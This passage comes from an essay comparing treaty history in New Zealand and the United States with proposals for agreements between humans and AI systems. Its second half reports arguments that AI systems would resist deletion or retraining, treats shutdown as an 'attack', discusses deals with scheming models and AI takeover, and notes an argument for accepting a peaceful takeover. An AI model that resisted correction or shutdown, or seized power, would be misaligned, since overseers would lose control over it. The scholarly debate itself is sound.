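| Condition for leaving a treaty | The Crown's position |
|---|---|
| The parties did not foresee the change | Poor on population, because the English preamble mentions rapid emigration; better on the growth of the state |
| The old circumstances were an essential basis of consent | Arguable, because the chiefs signed as leaders of their people |
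| The change radically transforms what the parties still owe | Doubtful, because the Crown can still protect Māori land and authority |
| The party leaving did not cause the change by breaching the treaty | Poor, because confiscation and unfair purchases weakened the tribes |

Waldron thinks the last condition would be too strict if it stopped governments from ever relying on a change in their own outlook. He cites East Germany, which invoked changed circumstances to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1990, although its own change of attitude had helped cause them. But a change of policy is different from taking a treaty partner's land.

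His main comparison is with Turkey, which in 1914 repudiated treaties that gave foreigners special legal privileges there. In 1923 the Western powers conceded that such privileges no longer suited a modern state. The comparison is weak because those privileges belonged to powerful countries that eventually agreed to give them up, whereas the Treaty of Waitangi protects the weaker party, which has not agreed to give up its protections.

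American courts have sometimes reasoned in a similar way. Turtle Talk's *Article on the Treaty of Waitangi* likens Waldron's argument to the Supreme Court's decision in *Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation*, in which the passage of time and political change seemed to leave treaty rights without effect. In *McGirt*, however, the Court held that a century of state control could not substitute for an act of Congress.

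Waldron is more persuasive about who should receive redress. In a case reported in 2000, New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that only iwi could benefit from the redress for lost fishing rights, although many urban Māori relied on newer organisations. If redress is not reaching the descendants of the people who lost those rights, there is a good case for changing who receives it, which would revise the arrangement while keeping the promise.

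### Claims about a continuing relationship

Many Indigenous claims are more about how a treaty partner behaves now than about who owned the land in 1840. In *Ground-rules*, the Anishinaabe legal scholar Borrows (2006) sees treaties as law for a continuing relationship. He thinks they give Canada and New Zealand a better foundation than discovery, conquest or adverse possession (gaining title by occupying someone else's land for long enough), because treaties rest on consent and can benefit everyone who lives under them. If he is right, letting the Treaty of Waitangi lapse would end the Crown's duties to Māori but also remove the best justification for its authority.

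Other critics of redress ask why a wrong's history should matter if people suffer injustice today. Spinner-Halev (2007), in *From Historical to Enduring Injustice*, agrees that the present matters more, but uses history to explain why some injustices persist, not to assign blame. Equal rights and modest payments do little about exile, mistrust of the government or the loss of sacred land. According to a review of the later book *Enduring Injustice*, the term covers severe wrongs that have lasted at least two generations, resist the usual liberal remedies and will probably continue unless policies or attitudes change.

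The Sioux refusal of money for the Black Hills fits this description well. If Spinner-Halev is right, such an injustice ends only when the harm does, so no clause in a deed can end it. The review objects that the theory covers only groups with a strong shared story about their past, and so leaves out women and workers, whom liberal reforms have also failed. This is less of a problem for treaties than for a general theory of injustice, because the Indigenous parties usually have such a story.

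In *Strange Multiplicity*, James Tully applies the idea of a continuing relationship to whole constitutions. Tully (1995), in *Constitutionalism in an age of cultural diversity*, describes them as "chains of continual intercultural negotiations and agreements", much as the Haudenosaunee understood the Covenant Chain. No founding moment fixes the terms for good. An earlier chapter, *Diversity and contemporary constitutionalism*, gives three conventions that the negotiations should follow:

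- **Mutual recognition:** each people deals with the others as a people, in a form it accepts as its own.
- **Consent:** nobody changes the terms without the agreement of those they affect.
- **Cultural continuity:** a people keeps its laws and ways of life unless it agrees to change them.

These conventions prevent the stronger party from using Tully's openness to renegotiation to impose new terms. When the United States reopened the Fort Laramie treaty in 1877, it did so without the consent they require. The theory's weakness is that requiring consent also lets the stronger party veto changes, as it can with amendments to the Nisga'a treaty.

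### Reasons to close a settlement

People who had no part in the original wrong have planned their lives around current land ownership. Loewe, in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, argues that citizens have legitimate expectations, encouraged by the state, that no remedy can disregard. This argument is strongest where a claim would take someone's house or farm, and much weaker where the claimants want money or Crown land, because a government can guarantee private titles and still owe the claimants redress.

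Claimants can also benefit from finality. They get land and capital to use now, and protection from rival claims. Bielski (2016), in *Final Settlement Clauses in Treaty Settlement Legislation*, describes how Ngāi Tahu relied on its settlement when another iwi, Ngāti Apa, claimed land and resources in the same area. Ngāi Tahu argued that Parliament had meant the settlement there to be exclusive, which could have shut out a neighbouring iwi that had not settled anything.

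A settlement may also let both peoples stop arguing about the past. Te Ara uses the phrase "treaty fatigue" for the weariness that long negotiations can cause. But *Consigning Injustice to History with Political Apologies* warns against apologies that admit a wrong but deny that it still matters. Such an apology is a new wrong unless nothing of the old one remains.

On the democratic equality argument, citizens should not have different rights because of what their ancestors signed. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, expects the Treaty to become less relevant over the generations as everyone's equal worth "regardless of background" gains recognition. Spinner-Halev recounts that Pierre Trudeau, a former Canadian prime minister, worried that restoring Aboriginal rights would oblige Canada to do the same for French Canadians, Acadians and Japanese Canadians. These arguments are stronger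 against claims based on ancestry alone than against claims based on a treaty. People who inherit a government bond also have a right that their neighbours lack, and few would call that unequal citizenship. The comparison works less well when a treaty gives one people lasting authority over others who cannot vote in its institutions.

### Reasons to reopen one

A settlement takes much of its authority from consent, but that consent may have been reluctant or provisional. Mutu (2019), in *The Treaty Claims Settlement Process in New Zealand*, writes that the Crown agreed that the land it had confiscated from Waikato-Tainui was worth more than $12 billion, then made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $170 million. The tribe accepted reluctantly and insisted that the deal set no precedent, but the Crown used it as a benchmark for all other claimants. Mutu, a Māori scholar, has also written that many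 claimants sign for practical reasons, expecting a later generation to reopen the terms.

It may also be unclear who consented. Ratima's master's thesis in Māori studies, *Mana, Whanau and Full and Final Settlement* (1999), focuses on the rights of hapū and whānau (extended families) in negotiations. The Crown prefers to deal with large groups, so a vote of the wider iwi can permanently end the claim of a family that opposed the settlement.

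New information is another good reason to reopen a settlement, especially if the government had it when the settlement was made. The other side could not weigh the offer without knowing what it was giving up. If neither side knew, the case for reopening is less clear, since people who settle a dispute usually accept some risk that they are wrong.

Later generations' lack of consent is not a strong reason to let them disown a settlement. Today's taxpayers did not sign the Treaty either, so the Crown could disown its original promise for the same reason. Both peoples inherit an agreement's benefits along with its burdens. Young people have a stronger complaint if the benefits never reached them or if their grandparents had no real choice.

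### Closing the past but not the future

New Zealand's settlements are already a compromise on finality. According to Bielski, they generally close claims about what the Crown did before the September 1992 cut-off and leave its later conduct open to challenge. Under the Crown's own guidelines, a settlement must not affect ongoing Treaty rights. Bielski imagines a government that privatises fresh water after a finding that Māori have a customary property interest in it. An iwi that had already settled its claims over a river could object as freely as one with no settlement.

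The fisheries settlement of 1992 went further by closing "all claims (current and future)" by Māori to commercial fishing. In 2016 the government proposed an ocean sanctuary around the Kermadec Islands that would have reduced fishing quotas. Bielski uses the proposal to ask whether the 1992 clause would block a complaint about Crown action 24 years later. Courts usually give a narrow reading to laws that keep people out of court, but they have more reason to enforce one that the claimants accepted in exchange for redress. A clause that bars all claims on a subject is therefore much riskier for the weaker party than one that bars only claims about a past period.

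The compromise also depends on having somewhere to bring the later complaints, so ACT's plan to close the Waitangi Tribunal would weaken it.

A settlement can also limit the grounds for reopening it, for example to concealed information or an unforeseen change that defeats the agreement's purpose. Reviews at fixed intervals would let third parties plan, and an independent body could decide whether a ground applies.

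Failure to deliver what was promised should also be grounds for reopening a settlement. A government gets finality in exchange for land, money and promises, so its claim to finality is weak if it does not provide the land and money or keep the promises. Only the side that kept its word should then have the right to reopen the settlement, because otherwise a government could escape a settlement by breaking it.

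## What agreements between humans and digital minds have been proposed?

Settlers in New Zealand took about twenty years to equal the Māori population. Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and may have interests of their own, could multiply much faster, because anyone with spare hardware can copy software almost instantly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. People would have reason to keep building hardware as long as the minds' work paid for it.

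Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds would have interests that matter morally. Some think conscious experience is enough, some also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and others use goals or desires as the test. Scientists also disagree about what produces consciousness. Some proposals are therefore based on what humans might owe digital minds, and others only on the danger of fighting them.

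### Dividing resources with a population that can copy itself

Shulman and Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worry about two opposite mistakes. Humans might ignore the interests of digital minds that matter as much as humans do, or they might apply familiar rules of fairness to those minds and be left with nothing themselves. A digital mind could be a "super-beneficiary", which gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

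A universal basic income would be hard to share between humans and digital minds. Suppose a country of 10 million people pays each person $20,000 a year, at a cost of $200 billion. If the same budget also had to cover 90 million digital minds, an equal payment would fall to $2,000, which might support a digital mind but not a human. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be worse for humans, since it would go to whoever is cheapest to keep alive. And if every digital mind had a vote, the digital majority would control both the payments and property law.

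Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who cares only about total well-being should find the third option almost as good as the second. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90 percent as good as the first, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth. If the economy became 10,000 times larger, 0.01 percent of it would equal everything humans have today. If it grew only tenfold, humans would have a thousandth of what they have now, so the split would be a terrible deal for them in the early years.

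The division is easier to describe than to maintain once humans are a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and would design later generations to do the same. They also consider limits on copying, and test them by asking what people would accept for themselves. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably restrict its use. Three rules might then be fair to both kinds of mind:

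- A parent posts a bond large enough to support its offspring before creating them.
- The government issues a limited number of permits to reproduce.
- A mind that copies itself shares its vote with the copies, so an original and its 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote each.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper conflates the claims of one extraordinary individual with the combined claims of a crowd. The distinction matters in practice because limits on copying would restrain a crowd but not a single mind that gained a thousand times as much as a human from every dollar.

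### Turning a conflict into trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) ask how the law could make humans and AI systems less likely to fight, setting aside whether the systems are conscious. They consider systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan, and have goals that differ from their owners'. Under present law, such a system is property. Its owner would want to replace it with a more useful one, and it would have reason to resist because it could not pursue its goals after being deleted. The police and the government would side with the owner.

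Their model treats humans and AI systems as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is any attempt to permanently disempower the other side, so shutting down or retraining a system counts as one. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

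The AI systems do better by attacking, whatever humans do. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans do not. The same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

One remedy would be to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, for example by forbidding owners to delete them needlessly or change their goals, while still letting owners make them work. In the model, an obedient system receives 1,500 and humans receive 3,500. The peace holds because the system would get only 1,000 by rebelling and humans only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division gives the systems more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so the peace fails.

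Such protections are also hard to trust, because humans lose whatever the protections give AI systems. If AI systems are growing stronger, humans are the declining side in Fearon's model and have a reason to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts. A contract to keep the peace would be worthless, since a side that broke it successfully would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Without the threat of court-ordered damages, whichever side received its half of the bargain first would do best to give nothing back.

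In the model, each trade that both sides honour gives each side 3. A successful attack gives the attacker 5,000, but any attack ends trade permanently. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than a successful attack would have given it.

That calculation counts a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but adding trades is enough only if the discount from one trade to the next is small enough. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. A party that values next year's income a tenth less than this year's would need at least 176 trades a year. Frequent trade is easy to imagine, but each year's gains must also come to a little over a tenth of what an attack would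 win.

Salib and Goldstein add a right to own property, because contracts are of little use to a system that cannot keep what it earns. They also add a right to sue anyone who damages the system, because otherwise people could force it into bargains by threatening to destroy it. Corporations already have these rights to make contracts, own property and sue. But Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities or keep their affairs fully private. A system that could coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer need to trade.

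Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should be able to vote. Without the vote, AI systems would depend on a human legislature that could tax away their property. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies are in a similar position, and that governments seldom ruin them because doing so would end a profitable trade.

Even with contract rights, mutual attack remains a stable outcome in the model, since a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous. This would be more convincing than a declaration of goodwill because humans would be giving up some of the value of labour they could have commanded.

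### Legal rights or protection from harm

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues for similar rights in *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, but partly for the sake of the AI systems themselves. He thinks people concerned about AI have copied the animal welfare movement, which protects creatures that cannot speak for themselves. He expects advanced AI systems to be able to negotiate, plan and use the courts, so he compares them to adult humans, whose well-being depends mainly on the freedom to choose their work, earn money and own things. He describes the present legal status of AI systems as "functionally equivalent to slavery".

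One reader replied that the future may contain many kinds of digital mind, including some as vulnerable as children or animals, and that torture is worse than being unable to start a business. Barnett agreed that weaker minds matter, but he thinks economic rights would also prevent abuse, because a system could leave a cruel operator if it owned its hardware or could choose who ran it. Such rights would protect only minds able to use them, so the vulnerable ones would still need someone else to protect them. Other readers would avoid the problem by not creating minds that can suffer.

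*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further by proposing a "Synthetic Social Contract", under which an AI system would own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power it needs to exist. Nobody could take these away, much as nobody may take a person's organs. The contract would also protect AI systems from one another. The paper leaves open how to count individuals that can copy themselves. This matters because, if every copy had an inalienable claim to computing power, a system could enlarge its share of the world's computers by copying itself.

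### Promises through trusted people

Legal rights would require new laws, which could take many years. In the meantime, some researchers want companies to make credible promises to AI systems that may be hiding goals of their own. A system strong enough to seize power might demand a substantial share of control over the future. It would also want a larger offer to make up for the risk that humans would break their promise. If it thought there was a one in four chance that they would keep it, the offer would have to be four times as large. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* therefore focuses on earlier systems, which have little chance of taking over but could help humans stop more dangerous ones.

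An AI system cannot sue a company that breaks its word, but a human can. The scheme from Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, uses this fact in four steps:

1. A company offers an AI system compensation if it is safe and useful in ways that a contract can define.
2. The company signs separate contracts with several trusted people, since it cannot sign one with the system.
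3. If the system does its part and the company refuses to pay, any of these people can take the company to court.
4. The trusted people pass the compensation on to the AI system, as they have promised to do.

The law supports every step except the last. Nardo came to think that credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from the legal mechanism. One reader suggested that an escrow agent hold the money, so that the trusted people would only judge whether the AI system had earned it and would not be tempted to keep it. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of misaligned AI systems, within the law and without endangering humanity. If the systems' training data included documents about the foundation, they would have learned about it before anyone offered them a deal.

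Paying too early could be dangerous. Nardo would not hand over large resources until humanity was very secure, but would make small payments sooner to set a precedent, such as $100 to a malaria charity at the request of Anthropic's model Claude. It may also be unclear whom to pay, because current models have no identity or purpose that lasts for years.

A harder problem is that the company controls almost everything the AI system sees, so it could invent the contract. Nardo has no clever solution. A system with wide access to the internet could check more for itself, since faking a video call is harder than faking an email, but it would be harder for humans to monitor. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* discusses the reasons companies have to show models false information, as well as policies for honesty. It suggests that people's moral feelings about deception could make these policies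 more credible by giving humans another reason to follow through.

Stephen Fowler, another of Nardo's readers, objects to the whole approach. He thinks people are very unlikely to bargain successfully with systems that excel at manipulation, and that a culture of deal-making could lead individual researchers to negotiate on their own. Knight Lee replied that some would do so anyway, but conceded that the culture could make it more common. That risk is a good reason to let only a few accountable people make deals, as the foundation would.

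### What a company and some states have done

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, so a retired model could be run again. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record the model's preferences about how the company develops later models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. Anthropic set these terms itself, and its models have no way to enforce them.

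Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment. New Zealand, by contrast, made the former national park Te Urewera a legal person in 2014. The American laws obstruct contract rights like those Salib and Goldstein want, because a system that is not a legal person cannot sue. They are less of an obstacle to Nardo's scheme, in which all the contracts are between a company and humans.

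### Could rights hasten a loss of control?

AI systems with a right to own property could spend it on weapons, political influence or improvements to themselves. Salib and Goldstein accept that this is a serious danger, but think it arises only for moderately powerful systems. Weaker systems would gain too little from rights to become a threat, and a system that could defeat humanity without losing anything would have no use for rights. In their model, conflict with a moderately powerful system is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights would postpone a war. Humans could still be worse off if the system used the delay to become unbeatable.

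To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they could not improve their abilities without human oversight. They might also have to log how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation could help a system become ungovernable, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone.

The argument depends on the claim that conflict is otherwise almost certain, which follows from payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose. Their definition of a weak system also excludes the most awkward case. If a system that humans had been able to control became dangerous after earning some money, they would conclude that it had probably never been weak.

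Another worry is that humans could not take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to revoke them after a serious attack, and that overriding rights is less wrong when their only purpose was human safety. But this reply weakens their main argument, because an AI system has less reason to rely on rights that humans can easily revoke.

Giving AI systems rights might also make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict and that the law has ways to balance them, so an AI system could have rights without being immune from shutdown. In an emergency, any hearing would probably have to come after the shutdown, which would be fair to the system only if somebody had kept its weights.

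Barnett expects rights to make a violent takeover less likely, but he has also argued for embracing a peaceful takeover, which will not reassure people who want humans to stay in charge.

### Would trade remain worthwhile?

Humans and AI systems could still trade even if AI systems eventually do every job better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the job herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI system might pay humans to maintain its computers so it could use its own capacity for something it valued more.

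Whether an AI system gains by hiring humans depends on which resource it is short of. It gains if it is short of specialised chips, which humans do not need to survive. If it is short of energy, it would do better to do the work itself than to supply the energy that keeps humans alive. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

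Trade could also continue at wages too low for humans to live on. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people keep producing digital minds until wages barely cover the cost of running them, human workers competing with those minds may not survive without other income. Denying AI systems the right to copy themselves would not prevent this, because their owners could still copy them.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans learn skills that complement AI and invest in defences. One possible defence is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. AI systems would then have a reason not to attack even after human labour had lost its value, but that reason would be a threat instead of the benefits of trade.

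### Interests and consent

If present AI systems have no interests, humans owe them nothing for their own sake, and giving them rights would burden people for no moral gain. But waiting for certainty is also risky. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) predicts that if AI persons arrive before experts agree on what they are, people will most likely treat them as disposable property. Granting them full rights would avoid that wrong, but it might forbid some safety tests, such as confining a system to see how it behaves.

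Salib and Goldstein avoid the dilemma because their case for rights depends only on how a system behaves. Their case therefore gives no reason to grant rights to a digital mind that can suffer but will never be able to threaten anyone or offer anything in trade.

Consent is a separate problem because whoever trains a digital mind can shape what it wants. A company could build one that agrees to any terms and sincerely says it is content. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to genetically engineering children to have convenient preferences, which many people would find wrong even if the children grew up happy. They add that a digital mind, unlike a child, has no natural default, so its programmers must give it some preferences. The programmers may also be able to do this without leaving the suppressed desires that an engineered child might have.

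These replies are a stronger defense of creating contented minds than of treating those minds' agreement as proof that the terms are fair. The same doubt applies to a company's interviews with its own models. A model's acceptance of retirement would be better evidence if researchers could show that its training had not rewarded that answer.

### The history these authors use

Shulman and Bostrom warn that anyone who would favour humans over digital minds of equal moral status should first consider the doctrines people once used to justify oppression. They ask whether such favouritism would resemble a belief in racial supremacy.

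Salib and Goldstein cite the Peloponnesian War and the First World War as possible cases of a power attacking a rising rival before it became too strong. As evidence that trade promotes peace, they report that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. They also warn about insecure property, using the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

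Barnett comes closest to discussing the history of treaties. In his replies to readers of *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, he acknowledges that powerful groups have often subjugated weaker ones through slavery and colonialism, but adds that large nations often trade with small ones instead of invading them. He attributes the difference more to institutions and incentives than to moral values. He is fairly optimistic about AI because he thinks AI systems, unlike animals, will be able to negotiate and make agreements with humans. One reader replied that the people enslaved in North America were also able to negotiate and make agreements.

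## Which lessons from treaties apply to digital minds?

Today humans own the computers and write the laws, and an AI system cannot enforce a promise humans make to it. Its position is much like that of the Kiowas in 1903, whose treaty bound the United States only for as long as Congress wished. But if digital minds come to outnumber and outproduce humans, the positions will reverse, and humans will be like the Māori, who outnumbered the settlers forty to one when their chiefs signed a treaty but later became the minority.

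| | At signing | After digital minds outgrow humans |
|---|---|---|
| Who can break a promise at little cost | Humans | Digital minds |
| Who needs a judge the other side cannot remove | Digital minds | Humans |
| Whom humans most resemble | The United States in 1903 | Māori in 1896, outnumbered 17 to one |

This two-way comparison is an inference from the treaty record. It does not appear in the main proposals for digital minds, though Shulman and Bostrom recognise the danger of "one party trampling the other" once the balance of power has changed.

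A durable agreement therefore has to bind humans first and digital minds later. If it gave digital minds nothing at the start, they would have nothing to lose by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein point out that threats of punishment hardly deter a system that already expects humans to shut it down. Humans also have a selfish reason to accept limits early, because they may later depend on the same rules and judges. But good conduct at the start does not guarantee good treatment afterwards, as when militiamen killed the peaceful Delaware at Gnadenhutten.

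### Homelands and numbers

Native nations had land and governments before they signed treaties, so the treaties reserved rights they already held. Digital minds would begin on computers that somebody else owned, so a first agreement would have to grant them rights, and if humans broke it there would be no homeland to return. This weakens the digital minds' claim at signing. If they later became more powerful than humans, it would strengthen the human claim, because humans could say that they had kept their share and had not received it from anyone. The Sioux lost the Black Hills, but because they had held the land before the treaty, they could still press a claim to it a century later.

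Rapid growth makes any agreement harder to keep, because sudden changes in strength are the most likely to wreck a bargain. New Zealand's settler population took 18 years to grow thirtyfold. A digital population that doubled every six hours would do so in about 30 hours, if it had the hardware. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that wars, revolutions and confiscations might keep happening at their historical rate, but measured in digital time, so a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. They also think a race to grow may be more likely than an immediate attack, with coercion following once one side is dominant and can easily coerce the other. American dealings with Native nations followed a similar sequence, though Bostrom and Shulman do not draw the parallel.

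However, copies need computers and electricity, and people can meter both. George Washington could not stop settlers from crossing a long frontier, but whoever runs a data centre knows how much power it uses. The number of digital minds should therefore be easier to limit than settlement was, as long as those who want the limit control the supply of computers and electricity.

### Consent and counting

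In 1835 the American government signed a treaty for Cherokee removal with a minority of Cherokees who were willing to leave. A company that trains digital minds could go further and train a mind to be willing to sign. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that informed consent can reliably protect even AI systems as capable as a human adult, partly because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". The power to design a mind's preferences may make an agreement more durable, as Shulman and Bostrom hope, but it also makes the fairness of the terms harder to show.

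Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping earlier saved versions of a mind and letting them veto later changes to it. This would help only if the first version was free to object. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that powerful AI systems might find humans easy to persuade, in which case human consent to new terms would be as doubtful as digital consent is now.

It is also unclear who would count as an individual. Under the Medicine Lodge treaty, the two sides argued over whether three-fourths of the adult men had signed. Among digital minds, anyone with enough hardware could quickly create a three-fourths majority by copying minds. Shulman and Bostrom are unsure whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. In their later paper, they suggest that related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as the law holds people responsible for what they did years ago.

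Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, set aside the question of identity and ask whom a court could penalise. They think an AI system needs an "address", meaning a stable identity through which others can find it and hold it to its obligations. Courts can already arrest and sell a ship that causes harm if its owner is out of reach, and they would similarly let courts seize an AI agent's operating funds. This is a good remedy against one agent that breaks a contract, but probably a poor one against millions of minds that can move to other computers. All these uncertainties count against rules based on a headcount, such as votes or payments per mind.

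### Inspection

Developers can record what goes into training an AI system and examine its internal workings. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) suggests that researchers understand AI systems poorly, but better than they understand human brains. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, agrees. But in *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi describes neural networks as "opaque even to themselves", so sharing them would not make promises fully credible.

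Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector whose source code everyone can read. It would search private hardware, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of everything else. They add that cryptography could make some conduct easier to hide.

On balance, breaches of agreements with digital minds should be easier to detect than breaches of the Robinson treaties, where the Crown kept poor accounts of what it owed. But AI developers hold the records now, so inspection reveals much more about the AI systems' conduct than about the companies'. Digital minds would also need access to the companies' records. If the balance of power were reversed, humans would need access to the digital minds' records and someone they trusted to explain them.

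### No outside judge

Native nations sometimes had a third party to turn to. Britain was once a useful ally against the United States, and the federal government later sided with several nations against Washington State. No third party would have power over both humans and digital minds.

Assadi thinks self-interest could take its place. If AI systems owned property and humans no longer did any useful work, the systems would still leave human property alone, because each would fear losing its own property next. Filan objected that AI systems could adopt a rule of taking property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that any system may become obsolete one day, so none would want such a rule.

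American history is evidence against this reply, although Assadi cites it in support of property rights. According to Assadi, when Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees, other nations came to distrust its offers, which made later wars worse. But Native nations continued to cede land for decades. Settlers who watched the government take Native land do not seem to have feared for their own farms, probably because the law treated Native and settler landowners differently.

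Assadi also expects humans to be safer if many kinds of AI system join human society gradually than if a separate, powerful society of AIs suddenly appears. This is plausible, but by Assadi's account the Cherokees had successfully taken up the farming that Jefferson's policy encouraged, and Jackson removed them anyway. Integration may protect a group only if the law also makes it hard to single that group out.

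### What Indigenous writers say about AI

Most proposals for digital minds start from contracts, but several Indigenous writers start from kinship. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, in which animals, plants and stones can be relatives. On this view, people can owe a machine respect even if they haven't settled whether it is conscious. The paper quotes the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who wrote of seeking "covenants with other forms of life on a mutually agreeable basis".

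One of the four writers, Suzanne Kite, describes the Lakota *huŋká* ceremony for making human relatives, in which the person who wants the relationship gives presents and a feast. Kite draws a principle of reciprocity from the ceremony and extends that principle to the mines that supply materials for computers. The ceremony also suggests a test for promises to digital minds, though Kite does not propose it: whether the party making the promise shows it is serious by giving something up at the start.

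Other Indigenous people reject the idea of kinship with AI. Archer Pechawis, the Cree co-author, raised it at a dinner with mostly Native friends in 2018, and most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One guest wrote afterwards that AI had already advanced as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, would accept an AI as a relative, but he would treat it differently from a human one, just as he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

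In 2019 a group of mainly Indigenous technologists, artists and scholars held two workshops in Hawaii. Lewis (2020) collects their work in the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* and insists that there is no single Indigenous perspective. Anishinaabe participants proposed the *skabe*, a helper at ceremonies, as a model for AI that is neither a slave nor a tyrant. The community would have obligations to its helper in return. On the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's website, a Haudenosaunee writer wonders about teaching an AI the consensus procedures of the Great Law of Peace, the constitution of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy.

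The group's guidelines say Indigenous protocols, or customary rules of conduct, should shape the "use, role and rights of AI entities". They also call for a fundamental review of the concepts of ownership and property in data handling. Assadi's proposal, like Salib and Goldstein's, takes those concepts for granted.

These works offer a reason to treat a digital mind well even if it cannot threaten humans or trade with them. But they do not explain what would happen if a powerful AI ignored its obligations, so they cannot replace a means of enforcement.

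### Does the comparison misuse Indigenous history?

Comparing digital minds to Native nations may turn those nations' real losses into a parable about software that may have no interests. It may also let the descendants of settlers imagine themselves as the next victims while Indigenous claims remain unsettled. The organisers of the Hawaii workshops worried that outsiders misuse Indigenous knowledge by "cherry-picking" it. Lewis and colleagues write that their communities know what it is like "to be declared non-human". They take this as a reason not to enslave human-like machines, but others could easily repeat the insult by likening Indigenous people to machines.

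Another risk is getting the history wrong. Assadi cites Tasmania as a conquest that benefited the conquerors, and writes that the Aboriginal Tasmanians "gradually died out". But the Palawa, the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, still exist, and members of their community took part in the Hawaii workshops.

The comparison also leaves out Indigenous people today, for whom AI may be one more power to deal with. In the position paper that Lewis edited, the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga asks whether AI is "the new colonizer" and warns that it puts traditional knowledge at risk of appropriation on a global scale. Pechawis fears powerful AI systems that work for governments and corporations and act on the values that led to genocide. If he is right, Indigenous peoples could face a state and its AI systems together, and "humans" would not be a single party to any agreement.

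Others may object that contracts are a poor model for treaties like those of the Haudenosaunee, which *Treaties as Shoreline Technologies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes as continuing earlier relationships. *The Two Row Wampum*, from the Canadian Museum for Human Rights, describes a belt whose two rows stand for two peoples travelling side by side, each with its own laws and customs. Digital minds could hardly be that independent while they ran on computers that humans owned. A body that only measured shares and imposed penalties would also leave out much of what the Haudenosaunee meant by polishing the chain.

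*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's framework is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because it tries to adapt human rights to a world they may not fit. Using treaties between peoples as a model for digital minds has the same weakness.

These objections are strong reasons not to treat digital minds and Native nations as morally alike. They are weaker reasons not to compare how promises fail, because a judge who works for one party is a danger to the other, whoever the parties are.

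### One agreement under three designs

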